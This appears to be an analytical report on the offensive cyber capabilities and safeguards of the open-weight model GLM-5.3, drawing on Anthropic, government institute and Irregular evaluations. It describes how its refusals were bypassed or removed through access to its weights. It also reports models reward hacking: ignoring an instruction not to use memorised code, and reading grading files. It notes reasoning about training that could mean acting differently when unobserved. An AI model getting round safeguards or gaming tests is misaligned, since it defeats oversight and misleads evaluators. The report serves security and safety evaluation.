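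### An exploit for $20.40

The other session used GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller model. The model started from a known flaw in Chrome and produced a working exploit in eight hours of computing, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices for access to the model on its own servers, the run would have cost $20.40. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) gives the same figure and calls the attack reliable, but it is reporting Anthropic's result and doesn't independently confirm it.

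The more important finding is probably that a smaller model could do this at all. Flash needs less hardware than the full GLM-5.3, so more people can run it privately.

The $20.40 price is strikingly low, but it covers only a successful run. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5's one complete exploit in Codex cost even less, at $17.80, but it was the only success in 123 runs, three for each of the 41 flaws, at an average of about $10 each. Someone who didn't know in advance which flaw would work would have paid more than $1,200 for that exploit. The equivalent figure for Flash depends on how many runs fail for each success, and one session isn't enough to determine that. It also depends on the researcher, who presumably had some idea of which Chrome flaws were worth trying.

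The $20.40 also excludes the researcher's pay and training, and everything an attacker has to do after building the exploit, such as getting people to visit the page, finding victims who haven't updated Chrome since the fix, and avoiding being noticed. These costs may be small for a criminal group that already has the skills and the victims, but for a beginner they could easily be larger than the cost of building the exploit.

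The price applies only on Z.ai's own servers, where the company can screen requests. An attacker who wanted to avoid screening would have to buy or rent hardware that can run Flash. That could cost less per exploit for someone who used the hardware constantly, but much more for someone who needed it for only eight hours.

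## Anthropic's test of the safeguards

Anthropic also tested whether it could get past the refusals that Z.ai trained into GLM-5.3, which are the main protection left on a downloaded copy. It nearly always succeeded, though the test shows less about the quality of Z.ai's training than the high success rates suggest.

### Which safeguards survive a download

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) separates model-level safeguards, which are part of the model, from system-level safeguards, which the developer runs outside it. Of the five kinds in the table, only trained refusals are model-level.

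| Safeguard | What it does | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests that it recognises as harmful | Still there, but the user can remove them |
| Screening | Separate software checks requests and blocks dangerous ones | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse over time | Gone, because the developer can't see the activity |
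| Account bans | The developer cuts off a user it catches misusing the model | Gone, because there is no account |
| Access checks | The developer verifies who someone is before letting them in | Gone, because anyone can download the files |

On a closed model, these layers can make up for each other's failures. If someone talks the model out of a refusal, the screening may still block the request. If the screening also fails, monitoring may detect the pattern after a few more attempts, and the developer can close the account. On a private copy, refusal is the only safeguard, and nobody notices failed attempts to get around it.

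AISI writes that developers can't apply monitoring, screening and bans "universally" once the weights are public. Z.ai can still screen requests on its own service, and so can cloud companies that offer GLM-5.3, but an attacker can avoid that screening by using the model elsewhere.

The release is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can respond to a new bypass by changing the safeguards for every user at once. Z.ai could publish a version of GLM-5.3 with stronger refusals, but the old copies would still work, and the people most likely to misuse them would have no reason to update.

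Many copies of GLM-5.3 already exist. The page for Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, has shown 410,074 downloads in a single month, a figure that can include repeated downloads by automated systems. The page also linked to 37 compressed versions and three that other developers had trained further. Deleting Z.ai's files would not remove any of these copies. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

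### Three techniques, 50 attempts each

GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, such as a direct request to attack a critical system. Vonk reports that Anthropic tried three techniques for getting past these refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts for each. The techniques require different levels of access to the model.

| What the technique needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Safeguarded Claude models |
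|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to send the model messages | 64% | Refused |
| A kind of control that Anthropic's service doesn't offer | 92% | Anthropic could not try it |
| The model's weights | 100% | Anthropic could not try it |

The percentages correspond to 32, 46 and 50 successes in 50 attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 76% for the 64% result and about 81% to 97% for the 92% result. Where all 50 attempts succeeded, the true rate is probably above 93%. Although the samples are small, they are enough to show that each technique works at least about half the time in that setting.

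The narrow range of scenarios creates more uncertainty than the number of trials. Repeating similar scenarios 50 times gives a good estimate for those scenarios, but GLM-5.3 might resist more or less if the request or target were different.

The difference between a 64% and a 100% success rate hardly matters for someone with a private copy, who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, three in a row would all fail only about 5% of the time.

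*GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article from the hosting company Donweb, reports that the simulation ran no code, citing the news site The Decoder. The test therefore measured whether the model would go along with an attack, not whether the attack would have worked. Anthropic's exploit tests measured the model's ability, without any stated wish to do harm. It is reasonable to infer from the two together that GLM-5.3 could help a criminal and often would, but the inference could be wrong if getting past the refusals also made the model less useful.

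Anthropic partly checked this for the technique that needs the weights. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, down from more than 90%. It did no worse on science questions than before. This suggests that an attacker could remove the refusals without making the model less capable, although science questions only indirectly test whether it can still build exploits.

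### What the comparison with Claude measures

Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks "did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models". For two of the three techniques, this is because Anthropic's customers don't have the access those techniques need. The 92% and 100% results therefore compare a model anyone can download with one that stays on its developer's servers, and they don't show that Anthropic trained its models to refuse more reliably.

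If Claude's weights leaked, I would expect the leaked copy to lose most of its refusals too. AISI says that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training, a claim it makes about open-weight models in general, not just Chinese ones.

Anthropic could try only the message-only technique on both models. Claude refused, while GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time. That gap is too big to be chance, because even if Anthropic made only 50 attempts on Claude, 50 failures would put Claude's true compliance rate below about 7%.

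But the gap doesn't show the effect of training alone. The Claude models had their safeguards on, which may have included separate screening software, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its refusals. Two more tests would help separate the effects of training and screening. Anthropic could run the same attempts on Claude with the screening off, and anyone with an account could run them on GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, where the company's screening and monitoring should apply.

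CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2's safeguards had the same imbalance. CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including any screening, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with nothing added. It warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ.

An uneven comparison is right for judging what attackers can get, because they choose between products as they are and can get GLM-5.3's weights but not Claude's. It is a poor way to judge how carefully Z.ai trained its model, because only the 64% result is relevant to that. Anthropic didn't trust any existing safeguards enough to give Mythos Preview a general release.

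### What GLM-5.2 refused, and what it didn't

In its July tests, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. That jailbreak also tended to make the answers less detailed, so a model that complies does not always give its full help.

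CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each. The model never refused.

The likely reason is that the ExploitBench tasks don't mention a victim or a harmful purpose. A security engineer who wants to prove a bug is serious needs the same exploit as a criminal, and can ask for it in the same words. A model that refused both would be much less useful to defenders. CAISI wrote a malicious purpose into its 30 requests because so many hacking tasks have legitimate uses.

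AISI similarly reported that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

GLM-5.3 probably behaves similarly, because Z.ai could hardly have scored 54.4% on ExploitBench with a model that regularly refused to build exploits. If so, the 64% to 100% range applies only to attackers who reveal what they are doing. Someone who asks for an exploit without saying anything about the target may not need a bypass.

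Screening software that sees only the request has the same problem. But the developer of a closed model can also consider who is asking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

CAISI used single questions and public jailbreaks, while Anthropic used its own simulated scenarios. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so comparing the results doesn't show that refusals got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

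### Was GLM-5.3 released with safeguards?

Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" seems to contradict Z.ai, which says it added several layers of protection and strengthened them during the two-week delay. Vonk notes that Anthropic doesn't mention the delay, and argues that both accounts can be true because the refusals could be removed.

GLM-5.3 does have safeguards, though they depend on where the model is running. On Z.ai's own service, all the layers of protection the company described may be working, and Anthropic's results don't show otherwise. A downloaded copy still refuses most clearly harmful requests if it hasn't been altered, and it turned down more than 90% of them in Anthropic's own tests.

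Anthropic's statement is defensible because of the word "meaningful". The refusals can stop a person who asks plainly and gives up, but they do little against anyone more determined. That person doesn't need much skill either, because other developers put copies with weakened refusals online within days of the release.

Fasano and colleagues also call the safeguards "lax", which is harder to justify because it implies that Z.ai could have prevented the problem by taking more care. Better training might well have lowered the 64% figure, but it probably would have done much less to lower the 100% figure, because the technique behind that figure works directly on the weights. AISI says that no current approach guarantees the safety of an open-weight model, though several used together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

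eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes Z.ai's "trusted access" programme as covering sensitive exploit features. After the release, the programme could restrict access to those features only if the public version lacked them, and there is no sign that it does. Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench before it published the weights, and CAISI measured 61.1% afterwards. The two ran the benchmark differently, which could hide a small reduction in the model's capability, but a large one should still be visible.

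Z.ai has also given outsiders little evidence of how well its protections work. The model card reports 16 benchmarks of GLM-5.3's capabilities but no tests of what it refuses. CAISI noted the same gap for GLM-5.2. Publishing refusal rates from before and after the two-week delay would show whether the extra work made the model harder to misuse.

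## What government institutes measured

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's analysis, and Fasano and colleagues quote from it. The assessment is a useful check on Anthropic's results because CAISI doesn't sell a model, though a US government body isn't entirely neutral about how American and Chinese models compare. Institutes in Britain and Japan have also tested Z.ai's models.

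According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but clearly weaker than the best US models. On a measure that combines several tests, it was about four months behind them.

### CAISI's scores for GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 V8 flaws that Anthropic also used, while the best US score was 100%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US score was 44.4%.

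ExploitGym also starts from known flaws, but the attack has to go further. The model has to get its own code to run on a remote computer and read a secret stored there. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes the targets as the Linux kernel, V8 and other programs, protected by realistic defences such as strict sandboxing.

ExploitBench gives credit for each milestone, so a model can score well without completing many exploits. ExploitGym tests complete attacks on a wider range of software. That is probably why GLM-5.3 got about three-fifths of the best US score on ExploitBench but only about a fifth on ExploitGym.

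CAISI took each model's best result from three attempts at a task and gave partial credit. Taking the best result helps a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model that completes a task in one attempt out of five has about a 50% chance of completing it at least once in three attempts.

Even so, CAISI's ExploitGym score for GLM-5.3 is lower than the results on Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card, which lists 105 tasks solved in two hours (12% of the total) and 130 in six hours (15%). CAISI may have allowed less time for each attempt or used only some of the tasks. When ExploitGym first appeared, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 for 120. If the time limits were similar, Z.ai's counts would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with GPT-5.5 and behind Mythos Preview.

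The perfect score on ExploitBench makes that test a poor guide to how far ahead the best US model is, since a stronger model couldn't score higher. ExploitGym is more informative because the best US model failed more than half of it.

CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did. CAISI explained in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that it had disabled the system-level safeguards but left the trained refusals in place. An ordinary customer of the American companies would therefore get less hacking capability than these scores suggest. The version of GLM-5.3 that CAISI measured is close to the one anybody can download.

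### Turning scores into months

The July report also explains how CAISI combines scores from different benchmarks, and CAISI presumably used much the same method in September. The method is item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. It estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, so it can compare students who took different exams. CAISI treats the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

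In CAISI's version, the chance *p* that a model succeeds at a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. On CAISI's ability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. For example, a model with a 20% chance at a task has odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance.

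CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through the frontier US models, those more able than every earlier US model. An open-weight model's lag is the number of months from the date the line reached that model's level to the model's release.

As a rough example, GLM-5.3's ExploitGym score of 9.4% is odds of about 0.10, and the best US model's 44.4% is odds of about 0.80. The US model's odds are 7.7 times as high, which is about 355 points on CAISI's scale. The US line would take about four months to rise that far at 90 points a month, or about eight months at 45, though both rates are invented for this example. The calculation also treats all the tasks as equally hard. Their difficulty surely varies, so the true gap in ability is larger than 355 points.

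A lag in months therefore depends as much on how fast the leading models are improving as on how far behind the open-weight model is in ability. If US progress slowed, GLM-5.3's successor could be closer in ability to the best US model and still be more months behind.

Errors in measuring ability also affect the estimate. At 90 points a month, an error of 100 points changes it by more than a month. CAISI draws 95% confidence bands around its trend lines, and a model's band is wider when the model has taken fewer tests. The choice of date matters less. For GLM-5.3, counting from Z.ai's announcement rather than the release of the weights changes the estimate by half a month.

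The method also assumes that hacking is a single ability, which is only roughly true. In July, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. But on CTF-Archive, a collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A lag estimated mostly from exploit tests could be quite different from one estimated mostly from puzzles.

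### Four months behind in June and in August

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, about four months before GLM-5.2. In overall ability, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. Open-weight models may have been closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. In May, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability.

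Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came between the two GLM models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes didn't estimate its lag in months, and they warned that their estimate of its ability was less certain than usual because it came from ExploitBench alone.

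CAISI's ExploitBench scores for the leading open-weight models rose from 24% in June to 32% in July and 61.1% in August, assuming it counted the same way each time. But the models still lagged US models by about four months, which makes sense if the US models made a similar leap between February and April. In its July analysis, AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. It cautioned that GLM-5.2's short lag didn't show whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

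GLM-5.3 seems to have matched a good part of them. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This timing fits Anthropic's claim but doesn't prove it, because CAISI's line is a trend through many models, and a model that was a big advance could be well above it.

CAISI's ExploitBench scores allow a more direct comparison. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% in September, but the July report doesn't mention taking the best of three attempts. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 also rose from 21.4% in that report to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, possibly because the counting had changed. If Mythos Preview's score rose in the same proportion, it would be about 64%, slightly ahead of GLM-5.3. Either way, the two models are close on this test, though both scores include a lot of partial credit.

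### Why other estimates are longer

AISI made two estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind closed models, by finding a closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. The first estimate used 70 short tasks, covering skills such as exploiting websites and taking programs apart to see how they work. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical people who know little about security to tasks for experts.

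In simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. In the later UK AISI / CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 averaged step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

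AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gave less weight to the seven-month figure. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

In October, Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimated that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

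| Source | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Internal hacking tests |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Short tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | Simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Combined benchmarks |
| Vonk, on CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | Combined benchmarks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's index |

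CAISI and Epoch AI could both be right about GLM-5.3. Suppose its ability in August fell between that of Opus 4.6, from February, and that of Mythos Preview, from April. Its lag is six months if counted from Opus 4.6, the last closed model it had matched, and four months if counted from Mythos Preview, the first it had not. A trend line between the two models gives about five months. Because closed models improved so much between February and April, a small disagreement about GLM-5.3's ability can lead to a two-month disagreement about its lag.

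The starting date could also explain some of the difference. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, clearly before Mythos Preview, but counting back from mid-October gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. Counting from a model's release measures how fast Z.ai followed the leaders, while counting from today measures how old the best freely available ability is, which increases every week until someone releases a better open-weight model.

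The institutes also used different tasks, and AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 show that this alone can make a difference of almost three months. Each institute decides how much time and computing power a model gets. AISI thought its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't tried to tune the setup for them.

For the same reasons, the table is weak evidence about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI has the best evidence, because it compared 2025 and 2026 using similar tests and found that the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 would fit either range. The lag has probably shrunk since early 2025, but it's hard to say by how much, and nothing here shows that it shrank between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

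AISI calls the lag a preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. By its figures, the ability also gets cheaper during the lag. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17.

### Japan's test, run twice

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, reported on 2 October that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. But that test covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. The institute repeated the test with GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives a detailed account.

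The institute tested models on ExploitBench, generally giving them one attempt at each of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Models earned one point per milestone, up to 16 per flaw.

At first, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws, so the low score may not have meant that it was worse at hacking. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the turns.

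The problem was the software that passed messages between the model and the test. The institute changed three settings at once, mainly so that GLM-5.3 would get its earlier reasoning back on each turn. Otherwise, a model has to continue working on a long exploit without that reasoning. After the change, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every flaw, and its average rose to 8.34 points. The institute couldn't say how much each setting had contributed.

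| | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 8.34 | 5.22 | 3.37 |
| Flaws on which it reached the top stage | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Flaws on which it gained at least some control inside V8's sandbox | 31 | 19 | 5 |

The institute also retested GLM-5.2 with the new settings, so the comparison between the two GLM models is fair. GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high. The difference at the top stage is unlikely to be luck. If the models were equally good, all eight differences would be in the same direction only about one time in 128. The Opus 4.8 score is the same as in the earlier report, so that comparison is less fair. But CAISI also gave Opus 4.8 a much lower score in July than it gave GLM-5.3 in September.

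The Japanese test is independent evidence that GLM-5.3 can complete exploits, which is the most important part of Anthropic's claim. GLM-5.3 ran code of the attacker's choice on seven of the eight flaws where it reached the top stage. Seven successes in 41 attempts is 17%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be from about 9% to 31%, a range that includes Anthropic's 12.2%. The test didn't include Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether GLM-5.3 is "almost" as good.

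GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's test, 61.1% in CAISI's and 52.1% in the Japanese institute's. GLM-5.2 scored between 21% and 24.4% in all three. CAISI counted the best of three attempts, so its higher score is expected. The similar results make it unlikely that Z.ai exaggerated the improvement on this benchmark.

But all three used the same 41 flaws, so they share the benchmark's weaknesses. The Japanese institute, too, warns that GLM-5.3 may have reproduced solutions from its training data instead of working them out.

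As the failed first run shows, a low score for an open-weight model may mean only that the tester set it up badly. An attacker can change the settings, tools and instructions as often as they like, and the institute says that failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. CAISI had guarded against this problem with GLM-5.2 by using Z.ai's recommended settings, which included keeping the model's reasoning, and by checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results in other subjects.

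The institute's costs also give a better idea than Anthropic's $20.40 run of what an exploit costs when failed attempts are included. Trying to exploit all 41 flaws with GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours of recorded running time and cost an estimated $679.28, or about $97 for each of the seven exploits that ran code of the attacker's choice.

According to 日本時事新聞, the institute wants defenders to use such results when they decide which flaws to fix first. Security teams already consider how severe a flaw is and whether anyone has used it in an attack. The institute suggests they also consider whether a freely available model can exploit it, after checking which weakness the model actually used and whether their organisation runs the affected software. It has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against delaying a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

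## Irregular's simulated attacks on whole networks

Most of the tests so far measured whether GLM-5.3 could exploit one piece of software. In late October, the security company Irregular reported how the model did in simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attacks at least once, which was the best result of any open-weight model Irregular has tested but well short of the leading closed models. In separate tests, it repeatedly broke an explicit rule.

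Irregular tests new AI models for hacking ability, sometimes together with their developers. OpenAI, a competitor of Z.ai, calls Irregular one of its external cybersecurity testing partners. OpenAI has disclosed that a mistake in one of Irregular's test environments gave models access to the public internet. That test used hacking puzzles rather than simulated networks, and nothing connects the mistake to the GLM-5.3 results.

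### From one exploit to a whole network

An exploit typically gives an attacker control of one program or one machine, as in the attacks Fasano and colleagues tested. The attacker's target, such as a customer database, is often on a different machine with its own passwords and permissions. In the office building analogy, the burglar has reached one filing room and must use the keys and papers there to get into the company's other buildings.

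Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company built its benchmark of the same name, which tests whether models can attack whole networks. Irregular studies a real break-in and works out what decisions the attacker faced. It uses these to draw an attack tree, which maps the possible routes to the goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated network where a model can try those routes. The networks have realistic operating systems and websites, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how easily they are fooled, or a recording of a meeting in which someone mentions login details.

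The model has to plan a route, keep track of which passwords work on which machines, and detect when something has gone wrong. Irregular writes that models often do each task well on its own but fail when they have to combine them, because small errors build up or the model loses track of the network's actual state.

Recovering from mistakes can matter as much as technical skill. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the model will complete about 35% of its attacks. If it notices each failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it will complete about 90%.

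GLM-5.2 had the technical skill but didn't complete any scenario, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It often explored the network or got through an early stage, then failed to complete the remaining steps. On short tasks, its technical depth was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three did better on the long scenarios. AISI had found a similar weakness in its own network tests.

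### Three scenarios out of 13

GLM-5.3 got further. Pogorelec writes that in the three scenarios it completed, it started from a foothold in one application, reached services inside the network and coordinated its work across several machines. It also found alternative connections through the network, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting the target data. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai released them, and the model didn't refuse any of the 13 tasks.

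The table compares these results with Irregular's tests of GLM-5.2 and two OpenAI models. The OpenAI figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Scenarios completed at least once | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 of 13 | At most about 23% (calculated below) |
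| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |

The number of scenarios varies, so the tests were not identical. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) includes the same caution. If the scenarios were about equally hard, GLM-5.3's gap to GPT-6 Astra is much too big to be chance. Its gap to GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, since two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in ten.

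Three scenarios are also weak evidence on their own that GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2. If the two models were equally good and their results differed on all three scenarios, one of them would do better on all three a quarter of the time. But GLM-5.3 also did far better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so the improvement is probably real.

According to Pogorelec, Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The lag on this kind of test could be shorter, because GLM-5.3 may be better than GPT-5.2.

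Progress among the closed models was uneven. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, completed no scenario from start to finish, although it could search the web and take up to 1,000 actions per run. Irregular ran it in OpenAI's coding tool but used its own software for GPT-5.2, which may have affected the results.

### What "at least once" leaves out

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of its scenarios at least once, but only 28% of its attempts succeeded. The rates differ because even in the seven scenarios it completed, only about 44% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the scenarios it completed.

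As with CAISI's best-of-three scores, the number of scenarios completed at least once rises with the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of completing a scenario on each attempt has about a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts.

Neither Pogorelec nor AsiaOne says how many attempts GLM-5.3 had at each scenario or how many succeeded. If Irregular gave it equally many attempts at each of the 13 scenarios, its average success rate could be at most 23%, which would require it to succeed every time on the three it solved. The average would be about 10% if it succeeded on those three as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the seven it solved, and about 2% if it succeeded once in ten attempts at each of the three.

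GLM-5.3 is therefore probably less reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the 13 scenarios were Sol's 11 plus two harder ones, GLM-5.3 could have averaged up to 27% on Sol's 11, which would make the two models about level. Irregular still called Sol "unreliable" at carrying out many types of attack by itself from start to finish.

Reliability matters more for some kinds of attack than for others. Someone building an exploit can fail repeatedly on their own computer without the victim noticing. But in a network attack, the failures happen on the victim's machines, where they can set off an alarm, and the defenders may then close the route. The success rate per attempt is therefore the better measure of the danger to any one well-monitored company. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can try many companies once each. At a 10% success rate, attacking 100 companies would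 produce about ten break-ins.

Irregular acknowledges that its scenarios can't fully reproduce the complexity of a real network or the people defending it. Models have improved little on its separate tests of avoiding detection, where GPT-5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. On the network scenarios, by contrast, Astra's average was about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The results could also understate what GLM-5.3 can do with more computing power. In AISI's network tests, described in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models kept improving as they used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

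### Correct answers from memory

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reached its answers. It did this in two tests, and only one of them involved breaking a rule.

In one test, the researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. GLM-5.3 had probably seen much of the original code in training. Suppose the original program checks a message's length before copying it, and the researchers remove that check. A model that has memorized the original can spot the missing check without working out why the new code is dangerous.

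Irregular reviewed transcripts of the runs with help from an AI agent. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. The instructions allowed using remembered code, so doing so was not cheating. The model might have succeeded in some of these runs without it.

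In the other test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this a form of reward hacking, or getting the result a test rewards while defeating the test's purpose. The word "cheated" in the headline of Pogorelec's article is fair for this test, but the article doesn't say how often the model broke the rule.

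The rule may have been hard to follow. A person can silently compare a program with a remembered version, but a language model does much of its reasoning by writing text, so it may have difficulty using remembered code without writing it out. Still, it could have reported that it couldn't comply.

Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Without those models' results on the test that prohibited it, we can't tell whether GLM-5.3 ignores instructions unusually often.

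Z.ai had already disclosed that GLM-5.2 reward hacked more than GLM-5.1, according to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home*. In training, GLM-5.2 would read protected grading files or download reference solutions, so Z.ai built a guard against this. But blocking files and downloads doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers. Training can also reward a model for breaking the rules if the grader checks only whether the answer is correct.

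Højmark and Newman (2026), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found another sign that GLM-5.3 pays attention to how it is trained. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they report that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training. Their best guess is that this grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. In their examples, the model seems to be protecting goals its developer would want it to have. But a model that thinks about its training could behave differently when it believes nobody is training it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

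### Which scores this puts in doubt

Z.ai's 84.5% on CyberGym is probably the GLM-5.3 benchmark result most exposed to this problem. If the model remembers the repaired version of a program, it can compare that with the flawed code it is given, much as in Irregular's test, though it would still have to write an input that triggers the flaw.

ExploitBench gives every model the fix, so remembering the repaired code doesn't help there, though remembering an exploit would. Japan's AI Safety Institute warned about that risk. Memory is less likely to explain the previously unknown flaws in Anthropic's browser session, or the three network attacks, since Irregular builds its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. The memory finding therefore weakens Z.ai's claim about finding vulnerabilities more than it weakens Anthropic's claim about exploiting them.

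Scores on planted flaws may also overstate how well a model finds undiscovered flaws in real software. If a flaw has always been in a program, the model can't find it by comparing the code with a copy it remembers, because that copy has the same flaw.

### Relying on GLM-5.3

An attacker doesn't care whether a model recalled an exploit from memory, as long as the exploit works. But attackers need the model to follow some instructions, because one that ignores instructions to work slowly and leave certain machines alone may alert the victim.

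Disobedience is probably a bigger problem for defenders. A company that hires someone to test its network normally limits which machines the tester may attack and what data they may touch. A model that ignored those limits could interrupt a working system or break into someone else's, and the tester might be liable.

Irregular's test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would attack a machine it had been told not to attack. The rule it broke was about using remembered code, and it might be more likely to follow a ban on attacking a particular machine. Irregular advises organisations to find out how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or independence, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as check its answers. Defenders can enforce some limits without relying on the model to obey, for example by running it on an account that can read data but not change it.

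Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, according to AsiaOne. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and that he expected its leading labs to introduce corrective measures.

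## Why the results differ and what "Mythos-class" means

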